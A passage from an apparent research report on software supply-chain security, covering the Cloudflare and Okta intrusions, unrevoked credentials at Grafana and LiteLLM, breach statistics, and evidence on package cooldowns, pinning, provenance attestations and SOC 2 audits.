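In October 2023, two years before the Drift breach, intruders used stolen credentials to enter Okta's customer support system. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser sessions to it, and data in those recordings let the intruders impersonate logged-in users at several of its customers, including BeyondTrust, 1Password and Cloudflare, according to TechTarget.

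Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, noticed the intrusion on 18 October and published an account two days later. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues credited the company's quick response with containing the attack. The response did contain that day's intrusion, but the intruders had taken a set of credentials, and Cloudflare did not cancel all of them.

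Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed four, which Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas list in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. One was a token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems, where staff kept their internal wiki, bug reports and source code. Two were accounts used by other software, one with administrator rights over the bug reports and the other with access to the source code. The fourth gave access to a cloud environment behind Cloudflare's marketplace for website add-ons. Cloudflare had left all four active because it mistakenly thought they were unused.

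On 14 November, 27 days after the original theft, the intruders started testing which systems they could access with the four credentials. They tried to log in to Cloudflare's own Okta system and its customer dashboard, but both attempts failed. They did get into the marketplace environment, but it had no connection to the global network and held no customer data. The next day they entered the Atlassian systems, where they found no further significant barriers. They created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and by 22 November they had lasting access to the server.

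From there the intruders tried to reach a machine in a new data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use. They could try because Cloudflare had written an access rule but not enforced it, but the machine still refused them. They also tried and failed to reach Cloudflare's build, release, network configuration and alerting systems. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys, which staff must plug in or touch to log in. They report no sign that the intruders reached customer databases, encryption keys or the AI models on Cloudflare's network.

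The intruders viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and packed up 76 of them, which the company treated as stolen although it could not confirm that they had left its systems. They also opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million bug reports. These fractions are small because the intruders were after specific information, searching for pages about remote access, passwords and network design. Segmentation kept them from going beyond the Atlassian systems, but nothing seems to have restricted them inside those systems.

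This was a partial breach of the third level on the five-level scale, because source code was exposed but signing keys were not. Prince and colleagues consider Cloudflare's code less valuable than that of a company that distributes software, because Cloudflare sells a running service and already publishes much of its code. That reasoning would not apply to a frontier lab's training code.

Cloudflare detected the intruders nine days after their first probe. At 15:58 on 23 November they added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators, and an automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. The team disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert, and the last trace of the intruders dates from the next morning. They might have stayed longer if they had not added the account to the group. CrowdStrike, a security firm that Cloudflare hired, checked the investigation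 and found nothing the company had missed.

Because Cloudflare had left four credentials in place, it spent roughly six weeks replacing more than 5,000 credentials, physically separating its test systems, and reinstalling every machine in its global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection and replaced it even though they found nothing.

The kind of boundary that protected Cloudflare's build system was missing or too weak at 3CX. The intruders got in through one employee's tampered trading program, then reached the build systems and, through them, 3CX's customers. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different tools and probably different aims, and Cloudflare published a far more detailed account of which defences held.

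### One company, two attacks

Comparing a company with itself partly addresses the concern that well-defended firms may simply be better in every way. Cloudflare's internal boundaries held in 2023, but in 2025 it was one of the companies that lost data through Drift. According to IronCore Labs, that breach lasted from 9 to 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of it from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August.

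Cloudflare had spent six weeks on security after the first incident and had no obvious reason to be weaker by the second. But in the second, a supplier's token opened records held at Salesforce, which the boundaries inside Cloudflare's own network could not protect. The general quality of a company's security is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in the next attack, and the particular boundary the intruders have to cross is a better one.

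Okta, by contrast, was breached first, through its support system in 2023. It says that since late 2023 it has required the controls that later stopped the Drift token. The timing suggests that the breach led to the controls, though Okta's articles don't make the connection. Like OpenAI's phased rollout of a cooldown, this is a before-and-after case at one company in which several things changed at once.

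### Credentials that nobody cancelled

Failing to replace every leaked credential let intruders back into Cloudflare, and then back into Trivy in March 2026. Two more companies made the same mistake later that year. One was Grafana Labs, which makes widely used software for monitoring computer systems and was among the victims of the attack on TanStack. The malicious code ran on its build machines on 11 May and leaked credentials. Grafana rotated them the same day and thought it had replaced them all, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that it missed one.

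The missed credential belonged to an automated account. An intruder used it on the morning of 14 May, about 60 hours after the leak, and began copying Grafana's repositories that afternoon. A ransom demand followed on 15 May. Grafana refused to pay, in line with the FBI's published advice. Much of its code is public, but the intruder also took private repositories with internal tools, parts of the paid cloud product, and business contacts' names and email addresses.

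The same campaign hit OpenAI, which rotated every affected credential and found no further access. The two companies' circumstances differed because the code ran on Grafana's build machines, and such machines often hold more credentials than employees' devices. Even so, the later theft at Grafana depended on the one credential that remained.

A single automated account could copy all of Grafana's repositories, so one missed credential exposed them all. Narrower access would have limited the damage. The compromise did not spread from the repositories to the systems that run the cloud product. Mandiant, which Grafana hired, found no tampering in public code or in the production code that reaches users. Its investigators worked from Grafana's own logs, so their finding is independent but limited to what those logs recorded.

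Grafana says the intruder downloaded its code but did not alter it, yet its own timeline records malicious changes on 14 May and their reversal three days later. Both can be true only if the changes never reached the code that Grafana ships, which is what Mandiant's narrower finding covers.

LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 began with a smaller error than the first but had a worse outcome. On 27 May, someone at the company mistakenly published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an intruder used it to enter the platform and found a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM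 release*).

The platform needed only permission to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it a person's unrestricted token, so the intruder gained control of every repository. The intruder used that control to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and then targeted the release process.

The repository that controls LiteLLM's releases required approvals, which at first stopped the intruder from getting a malicious change through. The intruder then used the owner's token to turn off that requirement. Another rule normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed it that week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could release a version, and the intruder had the credentials of two.

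Wang points out that an owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway, so relaxing it may not have changed the outcome. Any boundary that one administrator controls offers little protection against a credential that can remove it. Apple's check on OpenAI's Mac applications was stronger in this respect, because no credential stolen from OpenAI could have turned it off.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the infected Docker images an hour later, after waking the people who could do so. The Docker image was not affected by the March attack, but this time the intruder controlled the release itself. Customers with a one-day cooldown on installing new versions would have been safe both times.

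The security firm Wiz estimated that users downloaded the version about 49,000 times (Martin 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, only five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release, but Mercor took more than a week to confirm its own breach in the spring.

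The October intruder entered through an experimental tool that was outside LiteLLM's pipeline but held a token with power over it, and so did not have to get past the pipeline repairs LiteLLM had planned after March.

| Organisation | Credentials left active | Why | Time until intruders are known to have used them | What they opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 2026 | Several project credentials | The team missed them | 18 days | The project's published code |
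| Cloudflare, 2023 | One token and three accounts | Staff thought nothing used them | 27 days | Wiki, bug reports, source code and an isolated cloud environment |
| Grafana, 2026 | One automated account's credential | Staff thought the rotation was complete | About 60 hours | All its code repositories |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | One master key | Staff marked it for cancellation and did not cancel it | 136 days | A token with control over every repository |

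In all four cases the organisation knew it had a problem and had begun to fix it. The later intrusion used credentials that should already have been revoked, so incomplete rotation is a better-established cause than most in these chains. We can't tell from these four cases how often incomplete rotation leads to harm, because a company that overlooked a key and suffered no harm would probably never learn of it, and would have no reason to publish if it did.

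The reasons in the table call for different remedies. Cancelling Cloudflare's four credentials would have caused almost no disruption if they had really been unused, so doubt about whether a credential is in use is a reason to cancel it. Grafana had an incomplete list of what had leaked. LiteLLM had the right list but did not finish the work, which a second person checking the list might have caught.

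After the second intrusion, each of these three companies stopped trying to work out which credentials had leaked. Cloudflare replaced every production credential, LiteLLM began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, and Grafana suspended all its GitHub applications before it had established the cause. This approach is slower and more disruptive, and Grafana had to freeze most code changes for more than a week, but it doesn't depend on correctly identifying the leaked credentials, which the companies had failed to do the first time.

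Credentials that expire by themselves also remove the risk that someone forgets to cancel one. Grafana now reopens a repository for changes only after moving it to short-lived credentials that give access to a narrow part of its systems. Such a credential would probably have expired during the 60 hours before the intruder came back.

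## Measurements across many attacks: how often suppliers are the way in, and which package controls help

Cloudflare, Grafana and LiteLLM published their accounts because something had gone wrong, so those accounts can't show how often attackers get in through suppliers, or how often a control stops an attack that nobody hears about. Surveys of thousands of breaches come closer to measuring how often attackers use suppliers. To study package controls, researchers have collected malicious packages from many attacks and measured how long each one stayed available and what evidence of origin it carried.

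### How often a breach involves a supplier

The most widely quoted figure, from the US telecoms company Verizon, is that 48% of breaches involved a third party, its term for a supplier. The figure appears in the press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026), which accompanied Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The report draws on cases that law-enforcement agencies, forensic firms, law firms and insurers contribute. Its data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so they cover the period of the Drift thefts but not the campaign of March 2026.

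The share of breaches involving a third party rose from 9% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Breaches Up 68% Year Over Year, According to DBIR* (2024). It was 30% in the next edition of Verizon's report, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

Part of the rise comes from a change of definition. In 2024 Verizon began to include breaches through flaws in suppliers' software. It had already counted breaches involving compromised suppliers, firms that hold other companies' data, and tampered software updates. ReversingLabs' *Verizon 2024 DBIR* (2024) quotes Verizon as calling its old definition "pedantic" and choosing "the broadest possible interpretation". ReversingLabs, which sells software supply-chain security, welcomed the change, while Dark Reading thought the new figures had as much to do with how breaches were counted as with attacks.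 Alex Pinto, who leads the research at Verizon, said in 2025 that the figure still included breaches through software flaws because a company's choice of supplier affects whether it is vulnerable.

That reasoning suits a company deciding whose software to buy, but it makes the figure too broad for measuring how often a breach spreads from one organisation to another, because an intruder can exploit a flaw in a product without entering its maker's systems.

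A rough calculation shows how much the definition might matter. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. If all of those flaws were in suppliers' software and Verizon counted every one as a third-party breach, subtracting them from the 48% of breaches that involved third parties leaves 17% in which a supplier was involved in some other way, such as losing a customer's data or credentials. The true share for these other routes is therefore between 17% and 48%, provided that Verizon calculated the 31% and 48% from the same set of breaches. The previous edition reported 30% for third-party breaches and 20% for exploited flaws, which gives a minimum of 10%. The rising minimum suggests that breaches through suppliers became more common even on a narrow definition, but it doesn't prove it, because the true share could have been anywhere above the minimum in either year.

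Other features of the method also lower the number. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if it confirms that data reached an unauthorised party, so OpenAI's Axios incident, in which probably nothing was stolen, would not count. An investigator who finds that an intruder logged in with a valid password may also record the cause as a stolen credential without discovering that the password came from a supplier.

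Verizon's sample also changes, from 12,195 breaches in the 2025 edition to more than 22,000 in the next, according to SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). A different mix of contributors can change a percentage even if attackers behave the same way. ReversingLabs itself first contributed data in 2024, the year the definition widened.

According to SOCRadar's summary, third parties were involved in 61% of breaches in manufacturing and 32% in healthcare. Because the share differs so much between these two industries, 48% is a poor estimate for an AI lab. Neither Verizon's release nor SOCRadar's summary gives a figure for AI developers.

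### Breaches that spread from one supplier to many firms

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, counts single breaches that affected other organisations, which are closer to a cascade or a common exposure. Its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports 38 supply-chain breaches that affected 206 organisations in the first half of 2026. Its *ITRC H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) reports 79 that affected 690 in the first half of 2025.

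HIPAA Journal reports that the number of affected organisations nearly doubled, from 660 in 2024 to 1,251 in 2025, although the centre recorded only one more attack. The steep rise in 2025 fits Verizon's, since the two periods overlap by ten months, and the fall came afterwards.

The fall does not show that attacks through suppliers have become rare. The March campaign took place within those six months, and the Australian police think it alone reached more than 1,000 organisations, about five times the centre's total for all supply-chain breaches. The centre's total is probably lower because it works from reported compromises of people's personal data. A company that had a cloud key stolen and replaced it may have had nobody to notify.

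Most of the corporate victims in one commercial dataset of supplier breaches were not publicly named. Black Kite, which monitors the security of companies' suppliers, counts only verified, publicly disclosed incidents. For 2025 it found 136 breaches at suppliers, with 719 publicly named customers affected. The breached suppliers reported about 26,000 more corporate victims without naming them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Huge "Shadow Layer" of Organizations Hit by Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). That is about 36 unnamed victims for each named one, so a lab missing from the public lists could easily be among the unnamed.

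### How many organisations the March campaign reached

Three counts of the TeamPCP campaign circulate, and they measure different things.

Help Net Security reports that the Australian police estimate the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 credentials. These figures appear to cover the whole campaign, which the police allege went on to hit TanStack and Mistral in May.

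In August the security firm CloudSEK published a much larger reconstruction, covering more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. StepSecurity, another security firm, analysed the same disclosure and counted 78,330 secrets at 2,186 organisations between 19 and 24 March. Corgea (2026), which sells tools for finding security flaws in code, compared these counts and stressed that they describe reconstructed exposure. They don't show how many organisations installed LiteLLM, because the data also cover the earlier Trivy stage, when SOCRadar thinks many of the named organisations were exposed.

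| Who counted | What the count covers | Organisations | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian police, in Help Net Security | Organisations hit in the whole campaign | More than 1,000 | More than 500,000 credentials |
| CloudSEK, in Corgea | Organisations whose credentials were exposed | More than 2,500 | About 434,000 pipelines |
| StepSecurity, in Corgea | Exposed secrets, 19 to 24 March | 2,186 | 78,330 secrets |

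The police count the fewest organisations and the most credentials. These counts are compatible because the police figures are minimums and cover a longer period, and the three groups may also treat duplicates differently. The number of pipelines is the hardest to interpret. It averages about 170 per organisation, and a large company can easily have that many, so it is a poor guide to how many companies were in danger.

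An exposure becomes an intrusion only after several further steps. The malicious code has to run where it can read a credential and send it out. An attacker then has to try the credential while it is still valid, and it has to give access to something that matters from wherever the attacker is connecting. The attempt to use Okta's Drift token failed at this last step because Salesforce refused the token from an unapproved address.

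TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* describes the 434,000 pipelines as "compromised", which skips all but the first of these steps. The FBI was more careful, saying the group's code had "potentially compromised" more than a thousand organisations.

Nobody has published the share of exposures that led to intrusions. In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders pursued about 0.6% of the organisations that downloaded the tampered update, but that figure is a poor guide to what happened in March. Those intruders were spies seeking particular targets, while stolen credentials can pass to many criminals with different aims. Mercor is the only victim in the AI industry that has confirmed an intrusion through the March release of LiteLLM.

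The exposure also lasted far longer than the packages were available. Corgea notes that one of the two malicious LiteLLM versions left a file that ran whenever Python started, so a machine could keep leaking until someone removed the file. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of the stolen keys still working in August, although the affected organisation insisted that it had rotated them. Slow replacement is common. Verizon's 2025 edition found that the median time to deal with secrets leaked into GitHub repositories was 94 days, Security Management reports.

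### Pinning

The best-known example of pinning at work is the official Docker image of LiteLLM, which escaped the March attack.

This is weaker evidence for pinning than it looks. The image pins its dependencies, but it also doesn't fetch LiteLLM from PyPI, so it would have been safe from the malicious packages with or without pins. The case for pinning depends more on how it works. A project that had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 would not have installed the malicious 1.82.7, however long it stayed online.

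But pins have to cover every dependency, including indirect ones. LiteLLM warned that a project could have received the malicious version through another package, such as an AI agent framework, that depended on LiteLLM without fixing a version. Pins also have to identify the code itself rather than just a version label, because the Trivy attackers moved existing labels to altered code.

A pinned project is exposed again whenever a pin changes, and many projects have automated those changes. GitHub's Dependabot checks for new versions of a project's dependencies and proposes updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that 56.2% of the update schedules set in Dependabot were daily, and that other automated tools merged about 8% of its proposals. Pinning every dependency gives a project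 most of the protection of a one-day cooldown if it accepts each update the next morning, but almost none if it accepts updates within minutes.

### How long malicious packages stay online

A cooldown, or waiting period before adopting a new package version, protects a project when it updates. Cooldowns began as a way to avoid broken software. Renovate, a tool similar to Dependabot, introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, and a project that had already adopted the withdrawn version could stop building. Tanaka and colleagues trace the newer cooldowns, which Dependabot and the main package managers added in 2025 and 2026, to concern about supply-chain attacks.

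*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which intruders used a maintainer's stolen account or token to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, including those of LiteLLM and Axios. These releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most two and a half days where the removal time is known. A strict one-day cooldown on installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, or 88%. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the remaining one is unknown.

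These figures may slightly understate the protection. For 20 of the releases, Santos-Grueiro knew only the latest time by which the registry must have removed them, so it probably removed some sooner.

A smaller sample gives a less favourable result. William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). With only ten attacks, each accounts for ten percentage points of the result.

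Santos-Grueiro also took a census of 4,229 malicious npm package versions that had security advisories between April 2023 and September 2026. It measures the time from publication to the advisory, which often comes after the package has been removed.

| Length of cooldown | Reconstructed releases kept out (of 41) | Malicious npm versions with an advisory by then (of 4,229) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
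| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The census is probably closer to what an ordinary npm user faces, because the 12 reconstructed attacks were all documented in detail and many hit famous packages that thousands of people watch. Malicious code in a little-known package can go unnoticed for longer. But the packages in the census come from only 33 incidents, and a few large campaigns account for much of the data, so one unusually slow or fast response by npm can shift the percentages a lot.

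Most of the benefit comes from the first day of waiting. Extending the wait from one day to seven blocks four more releases in the first sample and another seven percentage points in the second, but delays every update by six more days. The reconstructed releases that a one-day wait would have missed all came from two attacks, on the packages eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core.

Most projects that use a cooldown have chosen the longer wait anyway. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular open-source projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its cooldown feature in the first ten months. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 83 were for security.

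A cooldown also has to be configured correctly. Tanaka and colleagues left one project out of their sample because it had named the setting "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", so it had no delay even though its configuration file appeared to set one. pnpm, an alternative tool for installing npm packages, has applied a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but if no version that meets the request is old enough, it installs a newer one. In recent versions, pnpm enforces the delay strictly if the user sets it explicitly. Two machines in a lab could therefore both have a cooldown enabled but have quite different levels of protection.

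### A seven-day delay against five attacks

The table compares seven days (168 hours) with how long the malicious version was available, or went unnoticed, in five attacks.

| Attack | Time available or unnoticed | Share of the seven days | Would the delay have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | 0.4% | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours | 1% | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | 2% | Yes |
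| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | 3% | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Weeks | More than 100% | No |

According to *Dependency cooldowns: a simple supply chain fix*, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, at 22:32 UTC, and npm first heard of the problem more than four hours later. npm then removed the versions within an hour. In the first four cases, a customer using the delay would never have been offered the malicious version, and a one-day delay would have worked as well as a seven-day delay.

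XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Tanaka and colleagues describe the 2024 attack as a long campaign to win the trust of the project's maintainer, after which the attacker planted a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in the project's own releases. Nobody noticed for weeks, so a rule that holds new releases for seven days would have accepted the release, as it would have accepted the SolarWinds updates.

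The difference probably comes from the attackers' goals. The code in the LiteLLM and Nx attacks collected credentials as soon as it ran, which made it easy to notice, but its operators needed only a few hours. The tampered Axios versions installed a remote-control tool, but they were also likely to be noticed because they went to anyone who updated one of npm's most popular packages. An attacker who wants lasting access to a few important targets has reason to make the code hard to notice. Cooldowns have a good record against fast, conspicuous attacks, which make up most of the recent cases involving AI companies, but there is no reason to expect them to help much against patient attackers.

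Both of Santos-Grueiro's samples, and Woodruff's, also include only malicious releases that somebody found, so they exclude any attack like the one on XZ Utils that is still undiscovered. The 40 out of 41 is therefore the success rate against known attacks on packages, and the rate against all attacks must be lower by an unknown amount.

### Waiting for fixes

A cooldown delays good updates along with bad ones. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* points out that the delay does not address ordinary flaws in packages that are already published. A seven-day rule applied to every release can leave such a flaw open for a week after its fix appears.

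That week can matter because exploited flaws now start more breaches than stolen credentials do, and Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers were using 29% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 before anyone had disclosed them.

Yet most organisations take much longer than a week to install fixes. Munera reports that Verizon found organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw on that list, and had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. For a company that takes six weeks to install a fix, a seven-day cooldown probably changes nothing, since the fix is already old enough when the company installs it. The cooldown mainly delays fixes at companies that update fast, which should include frontier labs.

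Those companies can make exceptions. When a project publishes a fix for a serious flaw, someone can check that version and allow it at once while the rule still holds for everything else. This takes staff time and attention, but much less than reviewing every update. GitHub says Dependabot's cooldown is compatible with quick responses to critical security patches, although early users mostly rely on one general delay. Dependabot also offers separate delays for major, minor and small updates, but Tanaka and colleagues found that each was used in fewer than 10% of the configurations.

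On balance, the evidence favours a short delay before installing new package versions, with exceptions for urgent fixes. A one-day delay would have blocked most of the known attacks and adds little to the time a flaw stays unpatched. A seven-day delay is easier to justify on machines that hold signing keys or publishing credentials, where a bad package can do the most harm and a late update usually does less.

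### Relying on other people to find the malware

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait before installing new releases depend on people who install them sooner to discover the bad ones. The essay grants that most supply-chain attacks come to light within a few days. The worry is that if everyone waited a week, the discoveries would also come a week later.

How serious this is depends on who makes the discoveries. If victims make them by noticing something odd on their machines, universal waiting would remove the early victims and the warnings along with them. If researchers and automated scanners make them by reading each new package as it appears, they can do so whether or not anyone has installed it. An outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack versions after 20 minutes, which suggests that discovery doesn't depend on victims. Datadog, which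 makes one such scanner, warns that these tools recognise malware only when they have rules for the signs an attacker leaves. XZ Utils shows that a malicious release can also get past many people.

Knowing who found each malicious package, and how, would settle the argument, but none of the studies records this. The problem is still some way off. Only about 9% of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026, though pnpm's decision to make a one-day delay the default will raise adoption. A lab can also scan new releases during the delay, so that it contributes warnings as well as using them.

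### What a provenance attestation can prove

Provenance attestations record where a package came from, a factor that plays no part in cooldowns. On npm and PyPI, a project first tells the registry which repository and automated job may publish its packages, an arrangement called trusted publishing. When the job runs, it proves its identity to the registry without a stored password and receives a short-lived certificate. It uses the certificate to sign a statement naming the repository, the job and the branch or tag of the code. Anyone who installs the package can check the signature and see whether the statement names the project they expected.

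A valid attestation proves that a particular job in a particular repository produced the package, but not that the code is harmless, that anyone reviewed it, or that nothing interfered with the job while it ran.

Customers who checked attestations would not have caught the TanStack attack of May 2026. The malicious versions came out of the project's own publishing process, and their valid attestations correctly recorded that TanStack's own job, in TanStack's own repository, had built them.

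In Santos-Grueiro's census, attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. TanStack's 42 packages probably account for most of these, but other projects were also affected.

Axios is often wrongly cited as another malicious release with valid provenance. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a package maintainer targeted by the same campaign says that the tampered Axios release had valid provenance, but elsewhere writes only that the attestation would have named the right person if Axios had used trusted publishing for that release. Santos-Grueiro, who reconstructed the releases, found that the malicious ones carried no provenance, while earlier Axios releases had come from a trusted publisher. The article is still right that an intruder who controls a maintainer's computer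 can act as the maintainer, and that no signature can show whether the person named meant to publish.

### Missing evidence as a warning

The Axios case suggests that it is more useful to check whether a package that normally comes with evidence of origin is missing it. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package.

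Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on the 12 reconstructed attacks. It caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including both Axios versions and all eight Nx versions. It caught none of LiteLLM's malicious releases in March because LiteLLM had not published attestations before the attack, so there were none whose absence the rule could detect. In the larger census, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with.

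The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With it switched on, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. This usually happens when a maintainer publishes a fix for an older version by hand. One such release, the security fix semver 6.3.1, accounts for 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. pnpm blocked it as a "possible package takeover", and nearly a thousand projects that use the rule have had to write an exception for that version.

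Maintainers can avoid the problem by publishing their fixes through the usual automated job. In April 2026 the maintainers of another package, uuid, released the same security fix for three older versions. pnpm accepted the two they released through the job and blocked the third, which they released by hand. Five days later they published the third again through the job.

How much the rule adds to a cooldown depends on the set of attacks. In the reconstructed attacks, a one-day cooldown would have kept out 12 of the 17 malicious releases that the rule caught, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 16. A seven-day cooldown would leave more for the rule to catch in the census, where about 17% of the malicious versions, or roughly 720, had no advisory after seven days. The rule would have flagged about 260 of these. Neither control would have stopped the remaining 460 or so, which are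 11% of all malicious versions in the census.

The 11% figure is rough. It assumes that each package stayed online until its advisory appeared, which makes the cooldown look worse than it is. It also assumes that the versions npm removed had no attestations, which makes the rule look better than it is. About 70% of the versions the rule flagged came from two campaigns. Still, the calculation supports using the cooldown and the rule together, because a cooldown fails when nobody notices the malware in time, and the rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

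### Controls that only the publisher can use

Customers can't control how a supplier guards its publishing rights, but some registries let the supplier block the easiest way for attackers to get in. On npm, a project can refuse uploads that use a stored token. In the reconstructed attacks, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that intruders published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 they published from a maintainer's hijacked account.

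To guard against hijacked accounts, the Nodeland article proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve each release of a heavily used package. npm now offers a related option that holds a release until someone approves it with a second proof of identity. The October attack on LiteLLM shows how a two-person rule can fail, because the intruder held the credentials of two engineers who could approve a release.

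## Studies of audits: certificates, questionnaires and component lists

Customers can rarely see how a supplier protects its release process, its credentials or the data it stores, so they rely on audits. Audits differ in who conducts them, what they examine and how often they take place. There is little research on whether audits predict or prevent breaches.

### What each audit examines

| Audit | Who does the work | What they examine | When |
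|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm paid by the supplier | The security controls that the supplier puts in scope | Type 1 on a single date; Type 2 over several months |
| Security questionnaire | The supplier's staff, answering a customer | Whatever the customer asks about | Usually before a contract, then at intervals |
| Outside security rating | A rating firm such as Bitsight | Signs visible from the internet, such as infected machines and spam | Continuously |
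| Penetration test | Hired specialists who try to break in | The systems they have permission to attack | For a few days or weeks |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | An automated tool | A software project's practices and settings on GitHub | Whenever someone runs it |
| SBOM | An automated tool | The components of a piece of software | Ideally at every build |

A supplier has much influence over its SOC 2 report. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, describes a report for which Amazon's cloud business identified 92 controls as in scope and the accounting firm Ernst & Young evaluated them. The controls covered subjects including software development and threats such as hacking.

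SOC 2 covers how a firm manages its suppliers. TechInformed cites guidance from the accountants' institute that sets the standard, under which an auditor can use one of the SOC 2 criteria to report poor supplier management. But the auditor doesn't usually inspect the suppliers. According to Mondaq, SOC 2 reports may instead list the controls that a firm expects its service providers to have. A firm has no contract for an open-source package, so the package would seldom appear on such a list.

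### SOC 2 reports and breaches

Schoenfeld reports in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that about 29% of S&P 500 companies receive SOC audits, the family that includes SOC 2. Companies with these audits pay about $900,000 more a year in audit-related fees. Schoenfeld treats this as a minimum estimate of the benefit, assuming that managers buy an audit only if it is worth more than it costs. But the benefit could come from winning customers who require the report before signing a contract, even if the audit prevents no breaches.

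Schoenfeld doesn't measure breaches, and no published study seems to have tested whether firms with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches. A simple comparison of breach rates would be misleading because firms that buy these audits tend to handle more of other companies' data, which makes them more attractive targets. In the 2020 draft, Schoenfeld writes that the audits do not guarantee that a firm won't be breached, and that customers typically cannot hold the audit firm liable if a breach occurs.

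The nearest evidence comes from the financial statement audits that public companies must have. Auditors test controls on the computer systems that produce the figures, including controls on who can get into them. Earlier research had found that inspections by the US audit regulator improve audits, so *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) compared the clients of audit firms that the regulator first inspected at different times. Clients of inspected firms became less likely to have a data breach than clients of firms not yet inspected. An auditor's clients also had fewer breaches after another of its clients had one, which suggests that auditors pass on what they learn.

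This is fairly good evidence that better auditing prevents some breaches, because companies could not influence when the regulator inspected their auditors. It is weaker evidence that SOC 2 audits do. Liu studied public companies and found a larger effect at those that already had strong internal controls, whereas many AI suppliers are young private firms. The regulator's inspections also don't cover SOC 2 work, so SOC 2 auditors don't face the pressure that improved the audits in Liu's study.

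### Delve and LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM stated on its website that it was certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March 2026, two days after the first attack on LiteLLM, that the startup Delve had handled the certification. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits.

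An anonymous account had already published allegations against Delve on 18 March, according to *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* (Curry, 2026). The account's article, *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), accuses the company of producing fake evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions on behalf of "certification mills". Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, lists further accusations in *The Delve Scandal*, including that Delve sent clients to Indian firms disguised as American ones.

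Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. It said it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. On 24 March, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests.

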